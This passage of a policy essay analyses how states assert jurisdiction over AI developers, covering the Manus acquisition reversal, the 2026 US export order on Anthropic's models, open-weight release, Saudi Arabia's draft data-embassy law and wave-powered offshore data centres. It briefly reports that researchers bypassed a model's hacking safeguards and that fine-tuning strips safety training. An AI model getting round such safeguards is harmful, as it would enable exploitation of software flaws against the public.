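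In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that officials questioned the pair about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, though the practical difference may have been slight. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus Executives* (2026). No official has confirmed the restriction.

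On 27 April the NDRC announced that its office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. The notice from the official news agency Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons.

By then Meta had paid for Manus and taken on its staff, according to Quartz (2026). Meta complied anyway, perhaps because it did not want to risk the billions of dollars it earns each year from advertising in China, Semafor suggests. Manus became independent again on 1 September under its original founders. Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). On 8 October Manus's parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu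 Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

### China's claim over a Singapore company

Manus's home state was Singapore, by both incorporation and headquarters. China relied on its Foreign Investment Law, which covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Under review rules in force since 2021, officials can stop a foreigner from gaining control of a business in key technologies or important information technology. If the deal has already closed, they can order the parties to undo it, and the law allows no appeal.

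The NDRC has never explained how a sale between an American and a Singaporean company counted as investment in China. The article in Chambers, written from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, offers a plausible explanation. The decision refers to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in any company. On this reading, the team, technology and business formed one continuous project that began in Beijing, so Meta was investing indirectly in something Chinese. According to the article, nobody can tell in advance how much connection to China is enough for a deal to count.

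Zhou (2026), a lawyer at a Beijing firm, expects in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators will look at where a company's technology, people and data came from. Zhou also thinks the sale raised serious concerns under China's controls on technology exports. This second claim is harder to establish, because the most relevant entry in China's list of restricted technologies covers speech and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and it is unclear whether Manus's technology fits. The commerce ministry announced no finding on this question.

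Singapore did not defend the sale. One of its ministers, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China's intervention broke no local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States, according to Caixin Global (2026). A member of parliament later asked how the government protects companies based in Singapore from foreign regulators. The trade minister's answer, *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2026), begins by accepting that states can pass laws about conduct abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* says the government investigates only breaches of Singapore's own laws. A developer that moves to such a state can expect it neither to enforce the rules of the developer's former home nor to protect the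 developer from them.

Opinions differ on how many companies the decision will deter. According to Space War, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told AFP that China wanted to set a precedent to remind entrepreneurs not to transfer sensitive know-how abroad without approval. But Malay Mail (2026) quotes an observer who would not say that the decision ends Chinese companies' moves to Singapore, since China had let Manus relocate and stepped in only when an American company bought it.

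### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The term "foreign person" covered any organisation incorporated abroad and anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

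The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because of the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to apply controls to all foreigners, including those in allied countries.

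Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

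In July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review. Lutnick had ended the licence requirement for Mythos too, so that can't be the reason. The limit may have been Anthropic's own decision or part of what the company had promised the government.

The government published neither letter in the Federal Register, so their wording comes from the press. Bloomberg obtained the June 12 letter and printed it four days later. According to press accounts, the only source for what prompted the letter, an American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The Miami Herald reports that a person close to Anthropic told reporters the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Officials have confirmed the order. S&P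 Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

### Whether using a model exports it

Export law normally applies when someone sends goods abroad or reveals technology to a foreigner. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The June letter extended this rule to a foreigner who types a question into a model and reads the answer.

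Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law treats access to the model as an export. The user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, and in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself reveal it. The order was also hard to reconcile with the bureau's long-standing advice on cloud services and with the bill in Congress to give the bureau power over remote access.

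The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. With enough access, the rival could gradually copy the model's abilities. The essay replies that an engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls about a week later, before the case had properly tested these arguments. The same doubts don't apply to model weights. Anyone who receives the weights has the technology itself, so the United States would have a stronger legal case for forbidding a developer to send them abroad than it had for forbidding Anthropic to answer foreigners' questions. The Diffusion Rule's control on exporting weights was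 still in the regulations that summer, as National Law Review points out, although the department had stopped enforcing it. The formal repeal in November removed that general rule, but the department could still try to restrict a single company's exports of weights with another letter.

### Stopping a developer that wants to leave

The two governments used four grounds for jurisdiction between them. A state with a security standard could use each one against a developer that was leaving to avoid the standard.

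| Hook | How a government used it in 2026 | What it could do to a departing developer | How the developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | China treated Manus as a project begun in Beijing | Keep models trained at home under home rules | Train the next model abroad |
| People | China reportedly told two founders to stay | Hold founders and engineers who live at home or visit | Move them early and keep them away |
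| Ownership | China reversed the sale to Meta | Block a sale or a large foreign investment | Grow without selling control |
| Access | The US required licences for all foreign users | Cut off foreign customers and foreign staff | Move before an order arrives |

The technology hook fits a security standard best, because the standard protects something the developer has already made. A developer that incorporated in Norland, the lenient host state imagined earlier, would become a foreign person under American law. If the United States then controlled the export of its weights, the developer would need a licence to send them to its own new headquarters. The control would work only before the weights left, and a developer that moved first and trained its next model in Norland would have no weights to send from the United States.

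People are harder to replace than buildings, so stopping them from leaving the country is a powerful threat. Whether a government can do this depends on its political system. China could apparently keep two founders in the country just by talking to them, but an American official who tried this with Anthropic's founders would soon have to justify it in court. The United States can more easily limit what foreign employees see, as it did for two weeks in June. That would disrupt a developer, but it wouldn't stop anyone from leaving and might encourage foreign engineers to go.

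A state can use ownership rules to control a developer only when someone wants to buy or invest in it. But China defines control broadly, including investors who hold less than half the shares but can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Chinese agencies have also told leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI and Stepfun, to refuse American investment unless they get clearance, according to a Bloomberg report that Quartz cites. The United States used ownership rules against TikTok, requiring its Chinese parent to reduce its stake in the app's American business to below 20%.

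China's rules also let officials approve a sale with conditions, and Zhou notes that the American review body can do the same. A state could therefore approve a developer's sale to a foreign buyer on condition that the buyer keep protecting the weights at the required level. The state would still need a way to check that the buyer was doing so, since the buyer's data centres might be anywhere. Judging by the Manus case, the buyer's business in the state's market might be enough to make it cooperate.

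An access order hurts a developer by cutting its foreign sales. But the Anthropic order also took Fable away from Americans, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks. Such an order would work poorly against a developer that had already left the United States for Norland, because the developer could keep serving foreigners from there while the United States cut off only its own citizens.

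In the condition K > m + qA, these powers mostly raise m, the cost of moving, and they can do so even after a company has moved. Manus's investors thought they had sold the company for about $2 billion, but eight months later some of them had bought it back. Investors in the next company to leave China will probably allow for this risk. The Manus case adds much less to m for a developer with no plans to sell.

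### Suppliers outside American control

The June order also gave foreign customers a reason to depend less on American developers. At a G7 lunch that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies would suffer. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the lunch. Macron had an interest in making this argument, because France is home to Mistral, the strongest developer outside the United States and China.

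In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But this share had grown over about eighteen months, mostly before the order, and Chinese models are also cheaper. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they may not resemble governments or large companies.

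Macron's warning and the OpenRouter figure show only that customers had a motive to switch and alternatives available. A sudden change in usage in June, or a buyer that cited the order when it cancelled a contract, would be much better evidence that the order made customers switch. The customer with employees in Canada responded by suing to get Fable back.

A government that wants to depend on neither superpower has few options. About nine tenths of the compute behind frontier models is under American or Chinese control, according to National Law Review, and many national AI projects start from an American or Chinese model. The UAE built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national model is now also based on Qwen. Both countries still gain some independence because Qwen's weights are public, so neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy the UAE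 already has.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can avoid a rule on guarding model weights without relocating, by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The EU's Code of Practice and the American Diffusion Rule both made exceptions for public weights, since guarding a file that anyone can copy is pointless. But these exceptions also let a developer choose between paying to protect its weights and publishing them.

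Most frontier developers would lose more revenue by publishing their models than they would save on security. A developer that earns $5 billion a year from exclusive access to its model would not let rivals sell it just to avoid $200 million in security costs. But a developer that has few paying customers, and wants users and influence more than revenue, might gladly publish.

The Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter three days later could have stopped only Anthropic's own service, because publication can't be undone.

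*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for open-weight models. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 30 host public cloud sites with AI chips. For the others, an open model that runs on ordinary servers may be the only AI they can adapt to their own language and law without sending data abroad. Gomes, an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, argues that restrictions would push these users towards unapproved tools, smuggled chips and foreign providers, where regulators see less. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Chip smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, but not what they would do if developers stopped publishing weights.

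The case for limits starts with how easily a user can remove an open model's safeguards. Gomes accepts that this takes only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, but answers that researchers have done the same to a closed model, GPT-3.5, for less than 20 cents through the customisation service that OpenAI sold. That is a fair warning about such services, but OpenAI can close an abuser's account or change the service, while a developer that has published its weights can do neither. Gomes would instead build checks into the chips that run the models, which would leave the millions of chips already in use unchecked.

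A security standard is less useful the closer open models are to the frontier. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July it found another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Also in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. The leaderboard covers only coding, so the government's estimates are a better guide to general ability. But those estimates compare released models, and a thief might steal an unreleased one.

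If the gap stayed at six to eight months, an open model would match Fable 5 overall between December 2026 and February 2027. Guarding Fable's weights would then have kept thieves from getting that level of ability for little more than half a year. That delay is still useful, especially for a model that finds software flaws, because the software's owners can use the time to fix them. But it is a modest benefit for the effort of SL5, whose isolated networks take years to build, unless each new model is as dangerous as the last was and needs the same protection.

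States could make the protection last longer by also limiting which models developers may publish, for instance through the release licences that Trager and colleagues propose. But the open models closest to the frontier come from Chinese companies, and if even one state lets its developers publish, everyone else can get their models.

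## Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies

A company that builds or rents a data centre abroad normally comes under the host state's law. An exception is a data embassy, a data centre in one state to which another state's law applies by agreement or statute. Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg, to protect its government records. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would offer a similar arrangement to foreign governments, cloud companies and their customers. The host state would in effect offer a choice of law as a service, much as open ship registries do.

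### Estonia's backup in Luxembourg

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) traces the first data embassy to the large cyberattacks that hit Estonia in 2007, which showed how much the country relied on its government computer systems. Estonia wanted copies of its most important records stored where an attacker in Estonia couldn't reach them. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* reports ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents.

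The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, signed on 20 June 2017, invokes the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. That treaty bars a host state's officials from entering an embassy without the head of mission's consent. The agreement's preamble calls the convention "not sufficient" for hosting data, presumably because servers in someone else's data centre are not an embassy. The two states therefore created a separate protection. According to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*, immunity was to cover both the data and the servers, the location would stay secret, and only people with clearance could enter.

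The data embassy was slow to arrange. The agreement went to the Chambre des Députés, Luxembourg's parliament, in September 2017, and when Euronews (2019) reported on it in June 2019, six more transfers were still to come. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

Luxembourg gave up some control over a room on its territory to house Estonia's records, but this posed little risk to anyone else. Estonia would suffer most if someone stole the records, so it had a strong reason to protect them. It also wasn't using Luxembourg to escape a rule. Model weights are different because a thief can use them against people in other countries, who have no say in the agreement between host and guest.

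### Three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's finance minister announced in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies. The Saudi regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published the ten-page draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April and took comments until 14 May. O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA* that the draft mentions AI only in its title. The rest refers to "advanced technologies", which would include a data centre that trains or stores AI models. In its consultation notice, CST (2025) said that two of the law's three models were for major AI and cloud companies with customers around the world.

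A hub can be a whole data centre or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Under the draft, a guest country is a state that signs an agreement with Saudi Arabia, while a designated foreign state needs only Saudi approval.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
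|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | The guest country's government | A company with Saudi approval | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose data it holds | The guest government's | The operator's or its subscribers' | The provider's customers' |
| Whose law governs | The guest country's | The guest country's | A designated foreign state's, for customer content |
| Agreement between states | Required | Required, plus one with the operator | Not required |
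| What the host may still do | Enter in an emergency | The same, unless the parties agree otherwise | Act against harmful hosting |
| Protection after termination | For a period in the agreement between the states | For a period in the agreement between the states | 120 days, or longer if the notice says so |

The private hub is closest to Estonia's data embassy. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft's promise of "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". The agreement between the two states would define the extent of these protections. Saudi officials could enter to deal with a critical threat such as a fire or a national emergency.

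An extended hub involves a private operator, and the guest country would have to guarantee that the operator followed the relevant laws and international best practice in cybersecurity. This duty matters for a security standard because it would make a government answerable for a company's protections, but the term "best practice" leaves unclear which attackers the operator must be able to stop.

Virtual hubs are the least like embassies, because the provider is a Saudi company and its customers may be private firms whose governments have no agreement with the kingdom. The designated state's courts and authorities would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content. Content includes software and data, so it presumably includes model weights. But the kingdom would keep the right to "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting the content could be a harmful act against itself "or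 any other state".

The Saudi Council of Ministers could terminate any of these arrangements to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the foreign state ended. The 120-day period of continued protection would give customers time to move their data, but it would also apply if the kingdom terminated a virtual hub because of poor security. A thief copying one megabyte a second could take more than ten terabytes in that time, unless the authorities used their separate power to act against harmful hosting.

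### A draft without a law

The consultation closed more than eighteen months ago. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025) lists no later step, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, said in spring 2026 that the kingdom had not enacted the draft. There was no public sign of enactment by early December. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. Even if it were published at the end of December, the first hubs would have to wait until March 2027.

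Saudi Arabia has adopted rules for a special economic zone for cloud computing. They were due to take effect on 16 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Approves Governance Regulations For Four Special Economic Zones* (2026). Companies licensed to work in the zone are exempt from the ordinary Saudi laws on companies, commercial registration and trade names. They come under a separate Saudi regime instead, rather than a foreign law of their choice.

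Bahrain went further in 2018 with a law on cloud services for foreign parties. It allows foreign states' laws to apply to designated cloud environments, subject to case-by-case approval. The World Economic Forum mentions data in Bahrain that remains under Swiss law. The Forum's notable examples of newer data embassy models are Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft. The absence of an example from the United Arab Emirates is weak evidence that the UAE had no such statute by May 2026. The UAE has financial free zones with their own civil and commercial law. Abu Dhabi's zone applies English common law, but the UAE's federal criminal law still applies there.

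### When someone suspects a theft

A foreign developer might keep the weights of its best model in a Saudi data centre. If the monitoring system detected a large file being sent to an unknown address, the type of hub would determine who had the power to enter the building, order a fix, seize the equipment as evidence and punish whoever was responsible.

A commercial developer wouldn't normally be in a private hub, but a guest government might keep a copy of the developer's model there for its own use. If someone stole the model's weights, the guest government's staff, who run the site, could immediately cut the connection and secure the servers. Saudi police would have to stay outside unless the theft counted as an emergency. If a staff member had copied the weights, immunity could prevent a Saudi prosecution unless the guest country waived it, but the guest country could prosecute the employee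 at home. If the thief were a Saudi outsider, only Saudi police could make the arrest, and they would need the guest country to provide the evidence inside the hub.

In an extended hub, the guest country's regulator could order the operator to repair the fault and fine it under that country's law. Who could enter the site and seize equipment is less certain. According to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the rules for private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, which would keep Saudi police out in most cases. But CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the draft unclear about whether extended hubs get the same immunities. The guest country's police can't search a building in Saudi Arabia just because their country's law governs it. Unless the agreement between the states gives that power to them or to Saudi officers,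 nobody clearly has the right to take a server from an operator that refuses to cooperate.

The virtual hub splits authority over a single machine. The developer's weights are customer content, so the designated state would investigate their theft. Its courts could order the provider to produce, disclose or preserve the weights, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce a final order. But an order that the provider can appeal may take months to become final, and by then the thief could have all the weights. An order to preserve the weights also wouldn't require the provider to replace a lock or redesign a network.

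The building and the provider would presumably remain under ordinary Saudi law, so Saudi authorities could inspect the site, fine the company and prosecute its staff. Seizing a server would be harder, because the hardware belongs to a Saudi company but the file on it is under another state's exclusive jurisdiction. Saudi Arabia might rely on its right to act against harmful hosting, but that clause seems to have been written for customers who do harm rather than for victims of theft. The government would have to argue that storing dangerous weights insecurely is itself a harmful act.

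A virtual hub could also have customers from ten states in one building. Each state could set rules for its own customers' files, but the customers would share the same guards, and possibly the same network. Someone would have to set a common security level for the building, and only Saudi Arabia could do that.

### Strict law abroad, or lax law with good chips

Data embassies could help to spread a security standard. A state with strict security rules could sign an agreement for an extended hub, require the operator to meet RAND's SL4 and send its own inspectors. The agreement would give it the host state's advance consent to enter the building, which the European Commission lacks for buildings abroad under the AI Act. Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks such a hub could let the AI Act and other EU laws apply in Saudi Arabia without a complex procedure. EnterpriseAM relays a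 similar argument from Bloomberg that the United States could use data embassies to control computing power in the kingdom and keep China from acquiring advanced military AI through Saudi companies.

The same law could help a developer avoid a standard. Norland, the imaginary lenient state from earlier, needed cheap power and 40,000 chips to attract developers. With virtual hubs, it would need only a company register. A developer could incorporate a subsidiary in Norland, make it the customer of a Saudi provider and have Norland's law govern the weights. The draft lets customers choose only the law of the state where they are domiciled or incorporated, but incorporating a company can take as little as a day. Shipowners meet the requirements of open registries in much the same way.

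A ban on chip exports to Norland would achieve nothing in this case, because the chips would be in Saudi Arabia. Other governments would have to pressure Saudi Arabia instead, which would be harder because it is richer than Norland and a more valuable partner.

Which of these uses would prevail depends largely on which designated foreign states Saudi Arabia approves. According to O'Connell, a Saudi authority would review and approve each virtual hub together with its designated states. If it approved only states with an adequate security law, the subsidiary in Norland would gain nothing. But the law firms' accounts of the draft describe no criterion for approval and no requirement that a designated state have rules on protecting weights. Under the draft, the designated state is supposed to exercise appropriate oversight of the content, much as flag states are supposed to supervise their ships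 under the law of the sea. Other governments have little recourse against a negligent flag state, and they would have even less against Norland, because it wouldn't have signed anything.

Saudi Arabia has reasons to approve states readily, because the law is meant to attract investment and each additional designated state brings potential customers. But Saudi Arabia also has a reason to be cautious, because the United States could restrict its supply of chips. That risk would probably lead it to reject states that the US government regards as fronts for Chinese companies. It is less likely to reject a state whose only fault is lax protection of weights, because the published terms of American chip licences contain little about protecting them.

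Two other provisions could limit the damage from a lenient approval. Saudi Arabia would have the right to act against hosting that harms "any other state", so it could respond to a foreign government's complaint, though it wouldn't have to. The authority would also keep a register of all hubs, the foreign states linked to them and the agreements behind them. If that register were public, other governments could see who had chosen Norland's law and refuse to buy from them.

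A Saudi statute also can't cancel other states' claims. By granting "exclusive jurisdiction" to Norland, Saudi Arabia would give up some of its authority over the content. But the developer's home state could still give orders to the parent company, and the EU's security duty would apply if the parent sold the model in Europe. Incorporating in Norland would therefore work best for a developer that moved its parent company there too and did little business in strict states.

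Evasion looks like a serious risk mainly for virtual hubs. Private and extended hubs require another government to negotiate with the kingdom and take responsibility for the site, so a state that wanted to attract customers with lax rules would have to get Saudi Arabia to agree to this in writing. Virtual hubs don't require an agreement between governments, and they are also the type designed for large numbers of customers.

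### A framework from the World Economic Forum and Bain

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum published a framework for what it calls digital embassies, with the consulting firm Bain & Company. Executives from both signed the foreword. The Forum describes itself as impartial, but it gets much of its income from large companies, and Bain advises investors and businesses that could profit from new data centres. Both have an interest in making data embassies easier to set up. Even so, the paper warns about armed conflict, sanctions and weak laws that people could exploit.

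The framework is meant to support negotiations between states and is not binding. It recommends that only authorised officials see sensitive data and that the parties strictly define and log every request from the host state. An independent body, such as a joint commission, would regularly review technical records, audit results and important changes. Operators would commission independent audits and publish summaries of the findings. These arrangements would help with a suspected theft because the commission could agree in advance who may enter and who preserves the evidence.

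The encryption principle allows customers to encrypt their data end to end "without intermediary keys", so that no intermediary can read it. This would help protect model weights from the host state's intelligence service, which RAND considered a serious threat. The framework also recommends confidential computing to protect sensitive data in use. But a host that can't read the files can't tell whether they include frontier model weights, so the customer or the guest country would have to declare what the hub contains before the host could decide how much protection the site needs.

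The framework calls for open technical interfaces, written migration plans and regular exercises in moving work elsewhere, so that customers can leave. These measures make sense for a government that fears losing access to its records, and they would let a developer leave an insecure site quickly. However, they also lower m, the cost of moving, in the condition K > m + qA. A developer that could transfer its work from one hub to another in a week could more easily leave when a host or guest country raised its security requirements.

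The Forum says a global framework can define "minimum safeguards", but this one sets no minimum security level. It calls for "robust" encryption and audits suited to the sensitivity of the work, but doesn't specify which attackers a hub should withstand or a test it must pass. One operator could follow the advice with SL2 protections and another with SL4. The framework mainly addresses whether a guest can trust its host, and barely covers the risk to people elsewhere if someone stole a model from the hub.

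Two governments could write a security level into their agreement and have the joint commission test for it. A virtual hub may have no such agreement, so the level would have to come from the designated state's law or the conditions of Saudi approval.

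## Data centres at sea and in orbit

No state has territory on the high seas or in orbit, so a data centre there comes mainly under the law of the state that registers it. In theory, a developer could choose where to register, as shipowners do. Unlike a data embassy, the data centre would not need a host state willing to set aside some of its own law. The best-known plan for an AI haven at sea was an art project, and very little AI computing happens at sea or in orbit yet.

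### Ship, artificial island or neither

The law of the sea has no special rules for data centres, so lawyers have to fit them into older categories. McDonough Monroy, a doctoral fellow at Ghent University, thinks the category depends mainly on whether the structure can navigate. A structure that can navigate is arguably a ship, and on the high seas it is under its flag state's jurisdiction. One that can't is an artificial island or installation, under the jurisdiction of the state that put it there. The Law of the Sea Convention doesn't state this second rule for the high seas. McDonough Monroy infers it from two articles on pollution from seabed activities, which are weak support when the structure doesn't touch the seabed.

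The distance from the coast matters at least as much.

| Location | If it is a ship | If it is an artificial island or installation |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 nautical miles of a coast | Coastal state and flag state | Coastal state |
| 12 to 200 nautical miles | Flag state, but the coastal state controls energy production | Coastal state |
| High seas | Flag state | The state that deployed it, by inference |

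Article 56 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state rights over energy from water, currents and winds out to 200 nautical miles. A wave-powered data centre within that distance would therefore probably need the state's permission to operate, even if it counted as a ship.

An owner who registers a data centre nowhere is worse off than one who registers it in a lenient state, because foreign warships could board the unregistered data centre as they board tankers without a flag. Article 110 also allows boarding on grounds that include piracy, the slave trade and unauthorised broadcasting, but not poor protection of model weights. Lawyers disagree about what the boarding state may do next. McDonough Monroy takes the broad view that every state could enforce its own laws on a stateless data centre.

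Even whether a ship has a flag can be hard to settle. In January 2026 American forces seized the Marinera, a tanker that had painted a Russian flag on its hull as it crossed the Atlantic and claimed Russian registration. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Tanker Boardings Appear Consistent With International Law* (2026) notes that a ship cannot change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registration has really changed. An analysis in Just Security concluded that the seizure was hard to justify on the public evidence. The rule on changing flags could be difficult to apply to a data centre that drifted for years without calling at a port, because lawyers could dispute when its voyage had ended.

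A foreign navy can also board a ship with the flag state's consent. Panama gave it in December 2025, when the United States intercepted the tanker Centuries. Since 2004, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which all run large open registries, have signed agreements with the United States that set out how American forces can get permission to search ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. States could negotiate similar agreements for floating data centres.

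### BlueSea and HavenCo

At the end of October 2023, just as President Biden issued his order on AI, a company called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. This was supposedly a barge in international waters with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its own security force and the status of a sovereign state. The announcement got more than two million views, and some news sites reported the plan as real.

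The company and the barge were both fake, as Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* reported within days. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation" and sold clothing and digital collectibles. The artist Sterling Crispin, who promoted the project and listed himself as one of its researchers, answered Vice's questions only in character. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* traced the pictures to photographs of a real floating power plant in the Dominican Republic. McDonough Monroy's legal analysis treated the plan as real. The analysis is still useful for a real barge, but BlueSea is not evidence that any developer has tried to escape regulation by going to sea.

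In 2000 a company called HavenCo tried to host websites outside the jurisdiction of any recognised state. It sold server space on Sealand, a wartime sea fort about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the fort in the 1960s and declared it a country, but no state has recognised it. Britain extended its territorial sea from 3 to 12 miles in 1987 and regards the fort as being in its waters.

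HavenCo promised to host almost anything that other countries prohibited. It attracted only about a dozen customers, most of them online casinos, and depended on connections through Britain. Its founders fell out with the Bates family, who took over the business, and it was offline by the end of 2008. James Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) stresses that HavenCo had no effective legal protection against Sealand, its own host. A developer whose model weights are worth billions of dollars should worry about the same weakness, because it would want a court that could stop the host from seizing them.

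Pirate radio is a guide to how governments treat an offshore service they take seriously. European states agreed in 1965 to punish people who supplied pirate radio ships or bought advertising on their stations, and most of the British stations closed when Britain's law took effect in 1967. The Law of the Sea Convention later allowed states to arrest those responsible for unauthorised broadcasts that could be received in their territory. That power covers broadcasts to the general public, not private connections between a model and its customers. States would need a new agreement to use it against a data centre at sea, but they could cut off the centre's supplies and customers without one.

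### Panthalassa's drifting nodes

The American start-up Panthalassa has the most advanced real project. It builds steel "nodes" powered by waves. A node floats upright and bobs in the swell, which forces seawater up a pipe into a pressurised reservoir. The water runs back down through a turbine, which generates electricity for chips in a sealed container. The hull's shape also pushes the node forward, so the operator only has to steer it. This ability to navigate suggests a node would count as a ship.

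Investors led by Peter Thiel put $140 million into the company in May 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). It has since raised another $250 million at a valuation of $1.95 billion. Its third prototype was undergoing final checks in Washington state before going to sea, according to *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, written after the November elections. The prototype should generate about 30 kilowatts, and the first commercial version, planned for 2027, about 200.

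The article mentions no flag or registry. American law still reaches Panthalassa's owners, since a federal statute extends some criminal law, including the law against theft, to American companies' ships on the high seas. Balloun (2010), in *The True Obstacle to the Autonomy of Seasteads*, argued that American law enforcement was the main limit on the independence of floating settlements, and the argument applies at least as well to a company with offices in Oregon. An uncrewed node also needs people somewhere to steer and monitor it. Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, examine the flag state's authority over such control rooms. The police of the country where the control room is located can enter it regardless of the flag state's powers.

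An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so 200 kilowatts would power roughly 140 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need almost six years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Combining many nodes wouldn't help much, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. On land, each chip often has a connection to the others of 400 gigabits a second. Panthalassa relies on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which typically gives a terminal a few hundred megabits a second.

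Running a finished model needs far less communication. A user's question goes to the node and the answer comes back, as TechRadar describes, and the nodes can work independently. Latitude Media, which interviewed Panthalassa's chief executive, Garth Sheldon-Coulson, also lists reinforcement learning as a suitable use, in which a model makes many separate attempts at a task and learns from the results. Nodes could therefore generate the attempts while a data centre on land updated the model.

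Every node that ran the model would need its own copy of the weights, so a fleet of 500 nodes could add 500 places to protect.

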